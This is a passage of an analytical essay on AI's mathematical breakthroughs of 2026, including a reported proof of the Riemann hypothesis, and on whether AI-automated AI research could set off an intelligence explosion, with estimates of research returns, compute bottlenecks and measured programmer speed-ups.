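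The case for a larger effect therefore depends on what else the same methods can do. Yudkowsky expects them to make AI very good at anything "you can definitely test", including the work of improving AI. He compares the proof to a company announcing a million tons of uranium enriched to 15 percent. Such uranium is not weapons-grade, but enriching it that far takes more than four-fifths of the work needed to reach 90 percent. Tom Brown, a co-founder of Anthropic, made a similar but more hopeful argument at a summit. He said that many parts of science combine engineering and mathematics, and that within a year models could be once-in-a-generation scientists in key fields.

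Both arguments depend on how much valuable work AI developers can test quickly and reliably. Code and chip designs can probably be tested this way. A new drug needs trials that may take years, and it may never be clear whether a company chose the right strategy. If most valuable work is as hard to test as these, a system could be superhuman at proofs for a long time before it changed the economy much.

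Transforming the world also does not require such depth of skill. Thomas Newcomen, who built the first practical steam engine, was an ironmonger, and the machines that started the industrial revolution made little use of the most advanced mathematics of their day. Cheap AI of ordinary ability could likewise have enormous effects if it did most kinds of work.

A proof of the hypothesis by AI is stronger evidence that transformation is near if AI would be unlikely to produce one while transformation was still far away. Suppose someone thinks there is a 25 percent chance that transformative AI is near. If AI would have proved the hypothesis by now in 90 percent of the cases where it is near and 30 percent of the cases where it is not, a proof should raise their estimate to 50 percent. If the 30 percent were 1 percent instead, a proof should raise their estimate to 97 percent.

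The sceptics Aaronson describes would have put that second figure close to zero in 2006. Anyone who wants to remain calm now must argue that it was always much higher. The best evidence for that is that models of the same generation perform poorly on ordinary office work, such as the tasks Epoch took from its own staff.

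## What the solved problems of 2026 showed

AI solved its first fairly famous open problem in mathematics on May 20, 2026, and the most famous one, the Riemann hypothesis, exactly six months later. Kai Williams (2026), in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math’s most famous problem*, calls this the craziest half-year in the history of mathematics. The solutions varied enormously in cost and in how much human help they needed, so together they are better evidence about AI's abilities than the Riemann solution alone.

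### May to August

The problem solved in May came from Paul Erdős, who asked in 1946 how many pairs among *n* points on a flat surface can be exactly one unit apart. A square grid gives about two such pairs per point. Erdős knew of arrangements that give somewhat more, but he conjectured that the number of pairs can grow only barely faster than the number of points. An internal OpenAI model disproved the conjecture. According to Gizmodo's *An OpenAI Model ‘Disproved’ a Famous Math Conjecture*, OpenAI emailed the mathematician Will Sawin about the proof one Friday night, and by Monday he had decided to write a paper improving on it.

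In July, OpenAI's publicly available model GPT-5.6 Sol Ultra proved the cycle double cover conjecture, a 50-year-old problem about networks. The conjecture is that any network that stays connected when any one link is removed has a set of closed loops that together use every link exactly twice. The Algorithmic Bridge's *The month AI conquered math* reports that the prompt instructed the model to spend at least eight hours on the problem before giving up, and the model returned a proof after one hour.

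Later that month, Alpöge announced that Claude Fable had disproved the Jacobian conjecture, which dated from 1939. The conjecture concerns sets of polynomial formulas that turn several numbers into the same number of new ones. According to the conjecture, other polynomials can reverse the process if a certain quantity computed from the formulas' derivatives is the same nonzero number everywhere. A single counterexample refutes the conjecture, and checking one takes only routine algebra. Other people had verified the result by the next morning in London, as Roytburg (2026) reports in *Mathematicians grapple with a ‘very rapid and very unsettling change’*.

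In August OpenAI announced that an internal version of Astra, its next major model, had solved ten major problems, in areas such as sphere packing, group theory and quantum information. The solutions took about $2,000 worth of tokens at the prices OpenAI charged for its Sol model, or $200 a problem. Mowshowitz, in *OpenAI's Unreleased Model Astra Solves Ten Major Open Mathematics Problems*, points out that this figure leaves out the cost of developing Astra and of any failed attempts. Noam Brown of OpenAI said that the company had tried other major problems without success, though it had not spent much on each.

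The computer scientist Henry Yuen had spent a couple of years of graduate school on one of the ten problems. It concerns two players who share quantum particles but cannot talk to each other, and how fast their chance of winning every copy of a game shrinks as they play more copies at once. In 2016 Yuen proved a fairly slow rate, and he had always meant to come back and prove an exponential one. Astra's proof builds on his paper and establishes the exponential rate. A month earlier, Yuen had tried the problem on GPT-5.5, which made little progress.

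Alpöge then gave the ten problems to Claude Fable, with a generic prompt and no internet access, and had solutions to five of them within a day. He thought the two companies' models had used basically the same argument for only one of the five, so Fable was probably not repeating solutions it had somehow picked up. This suggests that existing models could already have solved several major problems if someone had asked, although it helped to know which problems to try. An AI can evidently reach a capability threshold some time before anyone notices.

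### Navier–Stokes

The Navier–Stokes problem is whether a smooth fluid flow can break down in finite time, with some quantity in the equations becoming infinite. In September an OpenAI model proved that it can if a smooth outside force acts on the fluid, which the official statement of the prize problem allows. Aaronson noted at the time that the case without an outside force was still open.

The computing for this proof cost at least $15 million, about 7,500 times as much as the tokens for all ten of August's solutions. The proof is also the hardest case to use as evidence of what AI can do alone. Alpöge and Tristan Buckmaster, a mathematician at New York University, were working on a rival proof. Buckmaster's account of their role differs substantially from OpenAI's, and Aaronson thinks OpenAI came in with vastly greater resources after hearing about progress on the problem. On November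 20, Alpöge and Buckmaster announced a stronger result, but few people noticed because Alpöge announced the proof of the Riemann hypothesis the same day.

### Hundreds of results in one day

On October 6, OpenAI released hundreds of math results at once, and sources disagree about the number. OpenAI counted 372 that solve open problems or make substantial progress on them, according to Slashdot's *OpenAI Unleashes Hundreds More Math Results Upon a Field Already In Shock* (2026). Other writers give 706 or 722. Leech, Fraser and Grietzer (2026) explain in *On mass-produced math* that 722 is the number of papers, and that several papers can deal with the same problem.

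Leech and colleagues also report how many problems the model attempted, which makes the release far more informative than a list of successes. OpenAI gave the model about 4,000 problems, and it made progress on 372, or roughly 9 percent. OpenAI counts 63 percent of the 372 as fully solved, which is about 6 percent of all the problems attempted. The model settled special cases in another 27 percent of the 372. The solved problems include 90 of the 500 that AI systems had ranked as the most important in mathematics. About a fifth of the results are counterexamples, and most of the rest prove or disprove a general statement. By October 10, OpenAI had withdrawn three proofs and repaired 14 others, which Leech and colleagues consider normal for research at this level.

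*OpenAI just posted hundreds more results on major math problems* (Dent, 2026) reports that most of the results came from one prompt to one AI agent. OpenAI's *Sharing AI progress in mathematics* says that the average result used about as much computing as three hours of ChatGPT Pro. Leech and colleagues estimate that this cost very roughly $100 to $1,000, far too little to pay for the swarms of 10,000 agents that OpenAI had used before. If failed attempts cost as much as successful ones, including them raises the cost of each success about 11 times, to between $1,000 and $11,000, which is still very cheap for a result that specialists had failed to find.

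OpenAI says the result closest to the Riemann hypothesis did not come from the standard procedure, so it probably took much more computing. In 199 pages, the model proved that the zeta function has no zeros with a real part above ⅞. By symmetry, none of the zeros the hypothesis is about have a real part below ⅛ either. Mathematicians had previously ruled out zeros only in a sliver of this region that narrows as the imaginary part grows. The number theorist Frank Calegari wrote that nobody had imagined proving something this strong without also proving the Riemann hypothesis.

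The new result was still far from the full Riemann hypothesis. It limits the error in estimates of the number of primes below *x* to roughly *x* to the power ⅞. For primes below a trillion, that limit is about 32 billion, almost as large as the number of primes itself. The Riemann hypothesis gives a limit of about 1.1 million.

### Six weeks to the Riemann hypothesis

Claude's first serious attempt on the Riemann hypothesis, in the summer, failed. Anthropic's *Learning more about Claude's mathematical capabilities* (2026) describes how Jarred Sumner, an employee who is not a mathematician, asked an unreleased version of Claude to work on the problem. It tried 650 ideas without success. Sumner told it to try again, then mostly sent messages such as "keep going" and "believe in yourself".

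In the second session, two of Claude's 60 or so subagents developed the main ideas, 13 contributed to them, and 30 tried and failed to find new ones. The rest checked the arguments or helped write the paper. Claude reached its partial result, the 67.2 percent bound, by combining recent work by four mathematicians with a paper from 2000. Anthropic did not expect these methods to lead to a proof of the hypothesis. Scientific American covered the result on August 12 under the title *No, Anthropic's AI didn't just solve math's hardest problem*. Alpöge announced the proof 100 days later.

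His route to it began with OpenAI's October release. Alpöge writes that he recognized one of its arguments as a relative of a method developed by the mathematician Sergei Stepanov. Stepanov's method proves a version of the Riemann hypothesis for a different kind of number system. To show that an equation has few solutions in that system, Stepanov constructed a polynomial that equals zero at every solution. A polynomial of degree 100 has at most 100 zeros, so the equation can have at most 100 solutions. If each solution is a zero of multiplicity ten, meaning that it counts as ten zeros, the equation can have at most ten solutions. The method's power comes from these repeated zeros, but finding them involves taking derivatives, and there is no obvious way to take the derivative of a whole number.

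Alpöge spent the next weeks looking for a substitute with Claude. He thought of combining two very different techniques that worked together in a simplified setting, and he guided Claude to the corresponding situation in the real problem. There they tried chains of "theta lifts", operations that turn one highly symmetrical function into another, with each lift serving as one more repetition. Claude suggested using about √*X* lifts for primes up to *X*, or about a million lifts for primes up to a trillion. Alpöge expected this one line to make other mathematicians "fall out of their chairs".

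According to the timeline in Alpöge's announcement, the work began on October 6, and they had a proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis on November 16, just under six weeks later. Alpöge says the work included all-nighters. The generalized hypothesis extends the Riemann Hypothesis from the zeta function to a family of related functions.

Alpöge chose the direction, and Claude did much of the technical work and had some of the best ideas. Much of the proof uses automorphic forms on higher-rank groups, a branch of number theory in which Alpöge says he has little mastery. He wrote that Claude "far outpaced me near the finish line", and that he was presenting a complete argument before he had mastered the mathematics around it.

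It is hard to say whether Claude could have done it without Alpöge. The attempt with a non-mathematician failed and the one with Alpöge, an expert, succeeded, but he also had OpenAI's new results to build on, more time and possibly a better model. To find out, someone would have to give the same model the same papers without an expert's help.

### Checking 17 million lines

Alpöge published the proof as about 17 million lines of Lean code, with no conventional paper. In a footnote, he said that a version in ordinary mathematical language came to more than 250,000 pages. *Human Mathematicians Can't Understand the AI Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (Landymore, 2026) reports that Alpöge later called this figure a joke. The real length was 60,000 pages, which is no easier to read in practice.

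Nobody had to read the proof of the Riemann hypothesis to know that it was right. The day after the announcement, the Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) declared full confidence in it. Experts had already vetted the statement of the hypothesis in Mathlib, Lean's shared library of mathematics, and two separate tools confirmed that Alpöge's code proves exactly that statement. Dozens of people compiled the code, and several independently written programs checked every step of the logic. Two of these programs come with a formal proof that they cannot accept a false argument. The checkers worked from a plain export of the proof, so malicious code in the original files could not affect them.

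Michael Rubinstein, a mathematician at the University of Waterloo, ran his own checks. In *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), he reports that all 175,187 files compiled and that the theorems depended only on Lean's three standard axioms.

Alpöge had predicted that people would massively simplify the argument, perhaps at once, and they did so in five days. On November 25, Luke Sernau and colleagues at Anthropic, again working with Claude, posted a Lean proof of the same theorems in about 76,000 lines, less than half a percent of the original length. It passed all of Rubinstein's checks the next day. Another version, intended to be easier to read, has 300,000 lines.

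An explanation for human readers is progressing more slowly. Rubinstein used Claude and two other AI systems to write a 265-page guide, but it still relies on 13 intermediate statements that it does not prove outright. The methods may also apply more broadly. *Progress toward proving the Extended Riemann Hypothesis* (Cook, 2026) describes progress made by the end of November on that still broader hypothesis.

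### What forecasters had expected

Few people expected the proof so soon. Days before the announcement, the central estimate on the forecasting site Metaculus was that the Riemann hypothesis would be settled in 2035. Häggström (2026) recalls in *Has the Riemann hypothesis fallen?* that the mathematician Terence Tao had suggested 2050 about a month earlier. Williams reports that superforecasters, people with unusually good forecasting records, gave a 10 percent chance that anyone would solve another Millennium problem by the end of the year.

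Claude did worse than any of them. Mowshowitz reports that when asked about the chance of a proof within 40 days, it answered 0.05 percent and said that anything above 0.5 percent would be "badly miscalibrated". When it reviewed its mistakes, the biggest it found was failing to consider that someone might be asking because a proof already existed.

Some of these forecasts are more defensible than they look. A 10 percent forecast isn't necessarily wrong when the event happens, since such events should happen one time in ten. Mowshowitz also notes that many Metaculus users rarely update their predictions, so users probably expected a date somewhat earlier than 2035. But the errors all underestimated AI, even though the forecasters had already seen it solve hundreds of problems that year.

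David Bessis, a former research mathematician, came closer. In April he had described a "nuclear scenario" in which, a year later, an AI company spends a few billion dollars on the hypothesis and produces a two-million-line Lean proof. In *Beyond the theorem economy*, Bessis (2026) says that when he reread this in November, he had come to expect it, possibly as early as 2027 or 2028. In a poll of his followers on X, 40 percent of 763 voters predicted an AI proof by the end of 2027. Alpöge announced the proof two days after Bessis gave a talk on the subject in Paris.

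This is a problem for anyone who hopes such feats will give warning in time to act, because this one came years before most experts expected it.

### How the record scores

The table compares the results of 2026 with the standard of solving any famous open problem on request. For each of the five demands, it gives the best result and the clearest evidence of a limit.

| Demand | Best result | Clearest limit |
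|---|---|---|
| Depth | The Riemann hypothesis, open for 167 years | P versus NP was still open in late November |
| Speed | One hour for the cycle double cover conjecture | Six weeks for the Riemann hypothesis |
| Independence | One prompt to one agent for most of October's results | An expert guided Claude through much of the Riemann proof |
| Cost | Very roughly $100 to $1,000 of computing for an average October result | At least $15 million for Navier–Stokes |
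| Range | 372 results across most broad areas of mathematics | No reported result on about 91 percent of the problems attempted in October |

AI did not meet the standard in 2026. The results in the middle column come from different cases, and no single case combined the greatest depth with the greatest speed. The hardest problems took weeks of expert guidance or millions of dollars.

That failure is much less serious than it would have been a year earlier, though. A model that solves 6 percent of major open problems at the first attempt, for the price of a used car or less, is already far more productive than any mathematician. The 91 percent also reflects a budget of a few hours per problem. Navier–Stokes shows that more computing can sometimes solve a problem that a smaller attempt would not, but nobody knows how many of the other 3,600 problems could be solved this way.

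### Whether the skill extends beyond mathematics

Yudkowsky compared the proof to partly enriched uranium because he expects its methods to extend to anything testable, and he thinks this could threaten human survival at any time. Williams considers that possible, but suggests that the intelligence needed for the Riemann hypothesis may not generalize far beyond abstract fields such as mathematics and coding. In that case, AI could solve the hardest problems in mathematics and still struggle to plan a wedding or produce a podcast.

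Results within mathematics somewhat support Yudkowsky's view. The October release covered most of mathematics and came from a single general procedure. Leech and colleagues recall that AI systems struggled with simple primary-school word problems only five years earlier. So the skill has at least spread widely across problems that look quite different to a mathematician.

Häggström thinks AI's success in mathematics will also carry over to AI research, which he says has much in common with mathematics. He notes that AI has also advanced tremendously in software engineering and cybersecurity over the past year. But in those two fields, as in mathematics, a computer can often check immediately whether an attempt has worked. Yudkowsky and Williams would both have predicted success there, so these advances don't show which of them is right. Better evidence would come from work that is testable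 but not abstract, such as designing a material and then measuring it in a laboratory. If progress there remained slow while AI kept improving quickly at mathematics, Williams's suggestion would look much stronger.

The Riemann proof shows how much easy checking matters. Alpöge could build on mathematics he had not mastered because Lean would reject any false step. A chemist who relied on Claude for a part of chemistry she didn't understand would need to run experiments to find the errors, and each experiment might take weeks.

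Another argument is that the skill depends on a particular kind of training. Mowshowitz quotes the writer Nabeel Qureshi, who thinks a truly general AI would not need much practice on expert financial models to match an average investment banker, because it could work out the principles for itself. If companies have to train AI separately for each kind of work, success in mathematics is weaker evidence of ability in other fields. AI could still learn to do bankers' work, though, since companies can collect financial models to train it on.

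The poor results on ordinary office work support Williams, though the comparison with mathematics is slightly unfair. Epoch tested public models, while unreleased models produced the October results and the Riemann proof. But public models also solved the cycle double cover conjecture and some of August's ten problems, so at least part of the gap between mathematics and office work is real.

Another argument for staying calm is that the Riemann hypothesis must have been easier than everyone thought. Nate Soares accepted this, but replied that radically better methods for building AI may also be easier to find than expected. He has a point, because people judged the difficulty of both by how long humans had failed at them, and that turned out to be a poor guide for the Riemann hypothesis. A long record of human failure is therefore weak evidence that better AI methods are far away, though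 this doesn't show that they are close.

### Theorems and understanding

Bessis (2026) thinks that counting the theorems AI can prove misses much of what mathematics is for, and opens *The fall of the theorem economy* with the mathematician William Thurston's remark that the product of mathematics is "clarity and understanding. Not theorems, by themselves." On this view, a 60,000-page proof that nobody can follow settles a question but doesn't yet give mathematicians much of what they wanted from the answer.

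After his old problem was solved, Yuen thought it might take him an afternoon to check the calculations, but he would still not know why anyone would have thought of trying that approach. A mathematician who knows why a method works can use it elsewhere. *Mathematics of the Future* (Etingof and Gerovitch, 2026) accepts that language models can now produce a decent result within an hour with little or no human help. It argues that the profession should reward understanding, judgment and explanation more, and rely less on publication lists.

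AI may also help people understand proofs. Sernau's team used Claude to shorten the Riemann proof, and Rubinstein had a first guide of 164 pages the day after the announcement. Elliot Glazer, a mathematician whom Mowshowitz quotes, expects that powerful mathematical ideas will always contain pieces that people can understand. Daniel Litt agrees but worries that nobody will do the work of understanding them. Universities might stop training new mathematicians, and the subject could die out because too few people care enough to continue it.

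The distinction matters less for whether AI transforms the world. People ran steam engines for more than a century before they had a good theory of heat, and an AI could use a theorem in its own work even if no human understood the proof. But the distinction matters a great deal for whether people stay in control of what follows, because they can use Lean to confirm that a theorem is true and still not know what it will make possible.

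### Markets and practical uses

The announcement came only days after Anthropic's stock-market debut (JavaNews.al, *Nga një mister 167-vjeçar te një zgjidhje me AI?*, 2026). Alpöge called the timing "horrible" and said that the obvious cynical explanation was false. He had asked Amodei whether he could announce the result and learned that the timing was constrained.

Investors were apparently indifferent to the proof. Mowshowitz discusses their response under the heading "The Market Does Not Care". Their indifference is weak evidence about what the proof means, because share prices depend on expected profits and nobody pays for a proof of the Riemann hypothesis. Investors might have been indifferent because they doubted that the same ability would soon do paid work, or because they were already counting on it.

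People who bet on mathematics reacted much more strongly. Within about a week, the odds that someone would settle P versus NP before 2028 rose from 5 percent to more than 50. Mowshowitz thinks the old odds were too low but calls the jump an overreaction. Bettors also put the chance of a verified answer within 37 days at 16 percent, which he considers too high.

The proof has had little practical use so far. In *The fallout from the proof of the Riemann hypothesis*, the mathematician Kit Yates (2026) does not expect it to lead directly to new technology, but he compares it to learning the structure of the atom before anyone had thought of nuclear power. The comparison is a fair reason not to rule out later uses, although plenty of deep mathematics has never had any.

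Several of the August results concern limits on what is possible. For example, OpenAI's model found a much lower ceiling on the size of binary codes, the sets of messages that computers can tell apart even after some bits have changed in transmission. Engineers can use that result to judge how much room they have for improvement, but it doesn't give them a better code.

Leech and colleagues give the practical value of October's zeta result as "none". The result removes chance from some algorithms, including one that tests whether a large number is prime, but the versions that rely on chance are already fast and extremely reliable. After 50 rounds of the usual test, the probability of mistaking a composite number for a prime is less than one in 10³⁰, so certainty would make no noticeable difference to a programmer.

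## AI that speeds up AI research

Many writers think the decisive threshold is AI that can do AI research, even if it can do little else. The idea goes back to the statistician I. J. Good, who argued in 1965 that a machine better than people at every intellectual task would also be better at designing machines. Each machine could then design a better one, a process he called an "intelligence explosion". More recent versions of the argument require only an AI that is good at AI research, because its successors could learn other work, such as nursing or law.

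Automating AI research also avoids several obstacles that slow AI down in other fields. The work happens almost entirely on computers, so it doesn't need robots. AI companies do the research themselves, so they don't have to persuade customers to adopt a new tool. Many results are easy to measure, such as whether a new training method lowers a model's error rate. It is harder to measure how well a model chooses what to try next, and the models that Epoch tested on its own staff's research tasks were poor at choosing.

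### Feedback and thresholds

A threshold effect occurs when a smooth change in a cause produces a sudden change in the kind of result. Yudkowsky and Soares give the example of a nuclear chain reaction, which crosses a threshold when each neutron produces more than one new neutron on average. They point out in the supplement to *If Anyone Builds It* that feedback loops often cause such effects, and that AI building smarter AI would be a feedback loop.

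Growth past the threshold can be gradual, as it was in the first nuclear reactor. When Enrico Fermi's team started the reactor in Chicago in December 1942, its multiplication factor was about 1.0006. Its output doubled every two minutes, which gave the team plenty of time to shut it down. The speed of a reaction's growth depends on both the multiplication factor and how long each generation of neutrons takes. Similarly, the speed of AI progress depends on how much each improvement helps with the next one and how long each improvement takes.

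Yudkowsky and Soares think their case for the danger of superintelligence doesn't depend on rapid self-improvement, because slower progress would lead to the same outcome. They think thresholds matter because people may have little time left if they wait until AI is slightly better than every human at every mental task.

### Returns to research

In a software intelligence explosion, AI progress accelerates through AI research on software alone, while computing hardware stays fixed. Software here includes algorithms and training methods. Its efficiency doubles when an AI of the same ability needs half as much computing.

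Whether such an explosion can happen depends mainly on the returns to research, *r*, which is the number of times software efficiency doubles when the total research effort to date doubles. If *r* is 2, doubling that total makes software four times as efficient.

While people do the research, effort grows only as fast as companies can hire. Once AI does it, twice as efficient software lets the same chips run twice as many AI researchers. At the same time, improvements get harder to find. Each doubling of efficiency requires cumulative effort to grow by a factor of 2^(1/r), so it takes 2^(1/r) times as much work as the previous doubling. Since twice as much work now gets done each month, each doubling takes

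2^(1/r) ÷ 2 = 2^(1/r − 1)

times as long as the one before. The table starts from a first doubling of 12 months.

| Returns to research (r) | Each doubling takes | First four doublings, in months | Time until software is about 1,000 times as efficient |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.71 times as long | 12, 8.5, 6, 4.2 | 40 months |
| 1.2 | 0.89 times as long | 12, 10.7, 9.5, 8.5 | A little over 6 years |
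| 1 | Just as long | 12, 12, 12, 12 | 10 years |
| 0.5 | Twice as long | 12, 24, 48, 96 | 1,023 years |

As in fission, the threshold is 1. Each doubling takes less time than the last if *r* is above 1, and more time if it is below 1. At *r* = 2, an infinite series of doublings would take only 12 / (1 − 0.71), or about 41 months. The first ten would take almost 40 months, and all the rest would take another five or six weeks.

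No real process can do that. A program needs some minimum number of operations to do a job, so on fixed hardware efficiency can't rise forever. The physical laws on Amodei's list set further limits. As software approaches these limits, improvements become harder to find, *r* falls below 1 and progress slows. An explosion would therefore end, and its importance depends on how far software can improve before then. There seems to be plenty of room, because a child learns to talk after hearing a tiny fraction of the number of words that a language model trains on.

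The 12-month starting point is only an illustration, and the whole timetable scales with it. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (MacAskill and Moorhouse, 2025) reports that the computing needed to train a model of fixed ability was falling about threefold a year, so efficiency doubled every seven or eight months. With AI doing the research, the first doubling might take much less time. If it took one month, the 41 months would shrink to less than three and a half.

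### Estimates of r

Researchers estimate *r* by comparing how quickly software has improved with how quickly research effort has grown. In 2024, researchers at Epoch AI did this for several kinds of software. For the chess program Stockfish, they measured how much less computation each new version needed to play equally well, and got an *r* of roughly 0.8. For computer vision, they got roughly 1.4. These estimates fall on opposite sides of the threshold, and both are uncertain.

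Eth and Davidson (2025), in *Will AI R&D automation cause a software intelligence explosion?*, used evidence of this kind to argue that the feedback could overcome diminishing returns, even without more chips. In a later paper, Davidson and Tom Houlden gave a best guess of 1.2 for *r*, with a plausible range of 0.4 to 3.6. If the first doubling takes 12 months and *r* is 3.6, each doubling is so much faster than the last that infinitely many would fit into about two and a half years. If *r* is 0.4, each doubling takes almost three times as long as the one before.

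A more recent review, *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (2026), also concludes that diminishing returns would probably not prevent an explosion, but notes that the data are limited and the models highly simplified. In addition, the computing power used for experiments grew at the same time as research staffs. If the extra computing power produced some of the progress, estimates that credit researchers with all of it overstate *r* for a period when the amount of hardware is fixed.

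### Training time and scarce chips

Training an AI from scratch takes months, and testing a new algorithm often requires a lot of computing power. Eth and Davidson think there may be ways around both obstacles. If software becomes twice as efficient, a company can train an equally good model in half the time instead of a better model in the same time. This should keep training time from stopping the process, but a company can't use the same gain for both shorter training and better models.

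A shortage of computing power for experiments is a more serious problem. A bakery with one oven cannot bake more bread by hiring more bakers, and an AI company with a fixed number of chips may likewise not be able to learn more by running more AI researchers. How much the shortage matters again depends on the elasticity of substitution, σ, this time between thinking and computing.

Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, made the first attempt to estimate σ, which measures how easily thinking can substitute for computing, at leading AI companies. Their two models gave opposite answers. In the baseline model, thinking is a good substitute for computing, so AI systems doing research could speed up progress without more chips. The other model accounts for experiments at the scale of the largest current systems, which need more computing as those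 systems grow. In that model σ is about 0, so extra thinking achieves almost nothing without a matching increase in computing.

Bottlenecks can be severe even when σ is well above 0. Suppose that research labor and computing power start out equally important, and a company increases its labor tenfold without adding computing power. At σ = 0, research gets no faster. At σ = 0.5, it gets 1.8 times faster, and even unlimited labor would only double its speed. At σ = 1, it gets 3.2 times faster, and adding more labor would keep speeding it up without limit.

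Davidson answered an earlier version of the objection in 2025. He argued that better researchers could choose their experiments more carefully, make fewer mistakes, stop unpromising tests early and learn more from small models. He also argued that as software becomes more efficient, the same chips can run more experiments on models of a given ability. The reply is convincing if small experiments are a good guide to large models. But some ideas help a small model and do nothing for a large one, and a company can find this out only by testing them on a large model, which is expensive.

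According to the 2026 review, the evidence on computing is mixed: the limited data suggest that a software explosion cannot happen if experiments need proportionally more computing as the largest training runs grow, but nobody knows whether they do. Better statistics may not settle this, because researchers and chips have mostly increased together. A more direct test would give a team many more AI researchers, keep its computing fixed and measure how much faster it makes discoveries.

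### The tasks left to people

Even with enough chips, research could slow down if only people can do some of the tasks. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) models this by assuming that each advance in AI lets the same computing do more research and also shrinks the share of research tasks that AI cannot do at all. The model leaves out shortages of computing for experiments and training.

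The outcome can depend on how quickly the share of research tasks left to people shrinks. If tasks cannot substitute for one another, halving that share at best doubles research output, as in the models of the whole economy. If each doubling of software efficiency also halved the human share, research would speed up as much as if AI did everything. If each doubling removed only a tenth of the human share, research output would rise by 11 percent, probably too little to offset the growing difficulty of finding improvements.

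*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) adds that a company might run short of data, or of the computing power to train AI or to run its AI researchers. Any of these shortages could limit how far better AI speeds up research. The feedback would then depend on the scarcest resource, and a company that solved one shortage might quickly run into another.

### The ladder in *AI 2027*

The best-known forecast of an intelligence explosion is *AI 2027*, a scenario that Kokotajlo and colleagues published in April 2025. It describes the process as a series of milestones and estimates how many times faster algorithms improve at each one than they would if people worked without AI.

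| Milestone | What the AI can do | Speed-up of algorithmic progress |
|---|---|---|
| Superhuman coder | Any programming task the best engineer at an AI company does, but faster and cheaply enough to run many copies | 5 times |
| Superhuman AI researcher | All the intellectual work of AI research, as well as the best human researcher | 25 times |
| Superintelligent AI researcher | AI research, far better than any human | 250 times |
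| Superintelligence | Nearly all intellectual tasks, far better than any human | 2,000 times |

In the scenario, AI goes from the first row to the last between March and December 2027. Progress is this fast mainly because AI speeds up the research. The team estimated that people working without AI would need about 19 years to get from a superhuman to a superintelligent AI researcher. At 25 times the human pace, this would take nine months, but the speed-up grows toward 250 along the way, which shortens the time to about four months.

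The speed-up for the superhuman coder is fairly low for an AI that gives a company almost unlimited programmers, because programming is only part of research and the experiments still need chips. The larger speed-ups in the other rows depend on AI also having good "research taste", meaning skill at choosing experiments and interpreting their results. Nobody has observed research at 250 times its normal pace, so these figures are informed guesses.

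The most detailed criticism, by a physicist who blogs as titotal, concerned the forecast of when superhuman coders would arrive. One version of the forecast assumed that each doubling in the length of tasks AI could do would take 10 percent less time than the one before. As with *r* above 1, infinitely many doublings then fit into a finite time. If the first takes four and a half months, the curve reaches infinite task length within 45 months, whatever length it starts from. Titotal argued that the team had little evidence for this curve and that it largely determined the result. The team accepted some of the criticisms and revised the model.

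In December 2025 the team published a successor, the AI Futures Model. Its first milestone is an automated coder that could replace a company's entire programming staff. It then calculates how much AI speeds up research by simulating how coding, computing for experiments and research taste combine. The new model put full automation of coding about three years later than the old one did, mostly because the team now expected AI to speed up research less before then. Whether an explosion follows depends largely on whether research taste improves faster than new ideas become harder to find.

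These forecasts are useful because people can check them against events as they happen. In *AI 2027*, AI makes algorithmic progress two to three times as fast by January 2027, so evidence from late 2026 can help test the forecast.

### From more code to faster progress

AI can write most of a company's code and still speed up the company's research only a little, partly because the proportion of code AI writes is a poor measure of the time it saves. An engineer who has to correct an AI five times may save very little time, even if the AI typed every line. And because AI makes code easier to write, people also write code they would not have bothered with before.

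Anthropic had reported an eightfold increase in its code output. In a July 2026 note for METR, Thomas Kwa, a researcher there, estimated how much this might have raised each researcher's output. He assumed that researchers had originally spent half their time coding and that the new code was as good as the old. Under a common economic formula, each researcher's output then rises by a factor of the square root of 8, or about 2.8. This estimate counts only the help with coding. Kwa stressed that this was his own view and that others at METR disagreed with it.

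A commenter suggested that the true figure could be lower if teams use the extra code to try out more product ideas but find good ones no more often than before. By Amdahl's law, if coding used to take half the time, even instant coding could only double the amount of research. Most of an eightfold increase in code would therefore have to be code that researchers could previously do without.

More productive researchers don't speed up AI progress in the same proportion either. If researchers and computing for experiments are equally important, and computing stays on its old course, research output rises by the square root of the increase in labor. An increase of 2.8 times then makes software improve about 1.7 times as fast. But models also improve because companies train them with more computing. MacAskill and Moorhouse put the yearly growth in training computing at 4.5-fold and the gains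 from software at about ninefold, so software accounts for roughly 60 percent of progress on a logarithmic scale. Overall progress therefore speeds up by

0.4 + 0.6 × 1.7 ≈ 1.4

By this calculation, an eightfold increase in code speeds up AI progress by 40 percent. Each step relies on a rough assumption, but the calculation explains how a large increase in code can have only a modest effect on research.

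### Measuring the speed-up of programmers

The speedup from AI has been difficult to measure directly. In a randomized trial, METR found that AI tools from early 2025 made experienced developers 19 percent slower, although the developers thought they were working faster. According to a METR progress report, newer tools seemed to be speeding developers up by February 2026.

METR had begun a larger trial in August 2025, but it explained in February that the trial had not worked because more and more developers refused to take part, not wanting to do any tasks without AI. The results were probably missing the people who benefited most, which would make AI look less useful than it was. METR had also cut the pay from $150 an hour to $50, which may have changed who volunteered.

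Surveys are easier to run but less reliable. In a survey METR published in May 2026, technical workers typically said AI made their work 1.4 to 2 times as valuable and three times as fast. The difference between value and speed is plausible, because people may spend the time they save on less important tasks. But workers in the earlier trial were wrong even about whether AI was helping them. The same month, METR criticized Anthropic for relying on a small staff survey in a report on the risks of automated research, partly because people struggle to answer such questions accurately.

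### What Google reported

AI can write most of a lab's code while doing much less of its research. *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases* (The News International, 2026) reports that AI writes over 75 percent of Google DeepMind's production code. The proportion of code changes made mostly with AI rose from about 44 percent in April to 91 percent in September, but about 88 percent of changes still needed repeated guidance or contributions from a person.

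Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (October 2026) found no significant acceleration of AI research from end to end. Some parts of the work were becoming automated, but people remained involved. According to the news site Decrypt, Google's internal measure of capability had been rising at a steady rate, and the company attributed Argon's above-trend score to more computing and investment.

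On November 29, however, Google DeepMind's chief, Koray Kavukcuoglu, said that recursive self-improvement, in which AI helps build its successors, was a major factor in the lab's growing capabilities. The company had released four Gemini 4 models between October 13 and November 18. Kavukcuoglu gave no figure, and as the lab's chief he has reasons to make its progress sound exciting, so the October report is better evidence.

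The two statements could both be true. If improvements are getting harder to find, a lab might need more and more help from AI just to keep its old pace. AI would then be a major factor in progress that was not accelerating. AI's contribution may also have grown in the weeks after Google gathered the data for its report.

### Twice as fast at Anthropic

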